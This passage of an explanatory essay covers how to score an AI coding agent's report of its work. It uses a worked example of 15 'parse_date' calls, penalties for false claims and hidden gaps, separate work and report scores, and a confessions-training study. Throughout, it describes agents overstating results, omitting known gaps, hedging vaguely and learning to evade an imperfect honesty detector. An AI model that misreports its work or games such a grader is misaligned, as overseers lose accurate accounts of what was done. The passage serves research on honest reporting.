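Most of these tricks work because the agent chooses which claims the grader scores. The grader can instead score the report's answer to a fixed question from the request, in this case "Which calls to `parse_date` now pass a time zone?" The report earns credit for the fraction of the 15 calls whose status it gives correctly. A refuted claim earns no credit and loses 3 points. The grader also deducts 1 point for each gap that the report doesn't identify but the agent knew about, as shown by its transcript.

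The informative report now scores 14/15, or 0.93. The bare "all" scores −4 because it is false and also omits the call in `export.py`. The narrow claim gets 2/15 for its two calls and loses a point for the same omission, for a total of −0.87. The vague verb, the silence and the blanket hedge each score −1. "Some may need changes" doesn't count as disclosure, because an agent could otherwise add it to every report. Splitting one answer into 13 sentences doesn't raise its score.

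The informative report loses only the 1/15 share for the fifteenth call, because the agent never saw that call. Used alone, a penalty for known gaps would reward an agent for not looking, since an agent that never searches knows of no gaps. The share for each correctly reported call gives the agent a reason to search.

Smyth and colleagues already count undisclosed gaps as misleading, but only to measure agents, not to train them. Hidden counterexamples, such as OverclaimBench's planted defects and DepBench's hidden tests, also expose incomplete work, but neither study examined what an agent learns when its reports are rewarded on this basis. An agent trained on planted calls might learn the usual hiding places, so the designers would have to keep varying them. In an ordinary repository, nobody has the complete list of 15 beforehand.

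The score for the report also has to stay separate from the score for the work. If one grader reads that the call in `export.py` still needs changing and lowers the task score, the agent learns not to mention it. Yang and colleagues propose a test that keeps the work fixed and compares an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged report. The task score should be identical for all three, and the reporting score should be highest for the faithful one. They include the over-hedged report because rewarding only the absence of false claims would encourage agents to leave things out.

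Scoring the work and the report separately creates a smaller problem if training adds the two scores together. An agent that changes nothing and says so gets 0 for the work and 1 for the report, for a total of 1. In the example, honest work still scores higher, with 13/15 for the code and 14/15 for the report, or 1.8 in total. Giving the report more weight would make doing nothing more attractive on hard tasks.

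OpenAI has tested a version of separate credit. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-5 model to follow its answer with an account of where it had fallen short. The reward for this "confession" depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer. When the answer contained a lie or left out a failing, the confession often disclosed it, and training modestly improved the confessions' honesty. The confession leaves the original report uncorrected, so the developer would need to read both.

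To apply such rules at scale, a model developer would probably need an automatic grader such as FaithDetector. At its measured error rates, the simple rule would work well on average. The grader would miss 13% of false claims, which would gain one point each, and catch the rest, which would lose three each, so a false claim would average about −2.5 points. A true claim would average about 0.9.

Training changes those rates, however, because it reinforces whatever scores well, including any kind of false claim that the detector tends to miss. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, and they leave open whether its feedback would make reports more faithful without slowing the work. A detector may well miss a bare "all" after an incomplete search, because the transcript may contain nothing that contradicts it. If the detector passed such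 claims, each would earn a point whether or not it was true, and the agent would have no reason to look for the fifteenth call.
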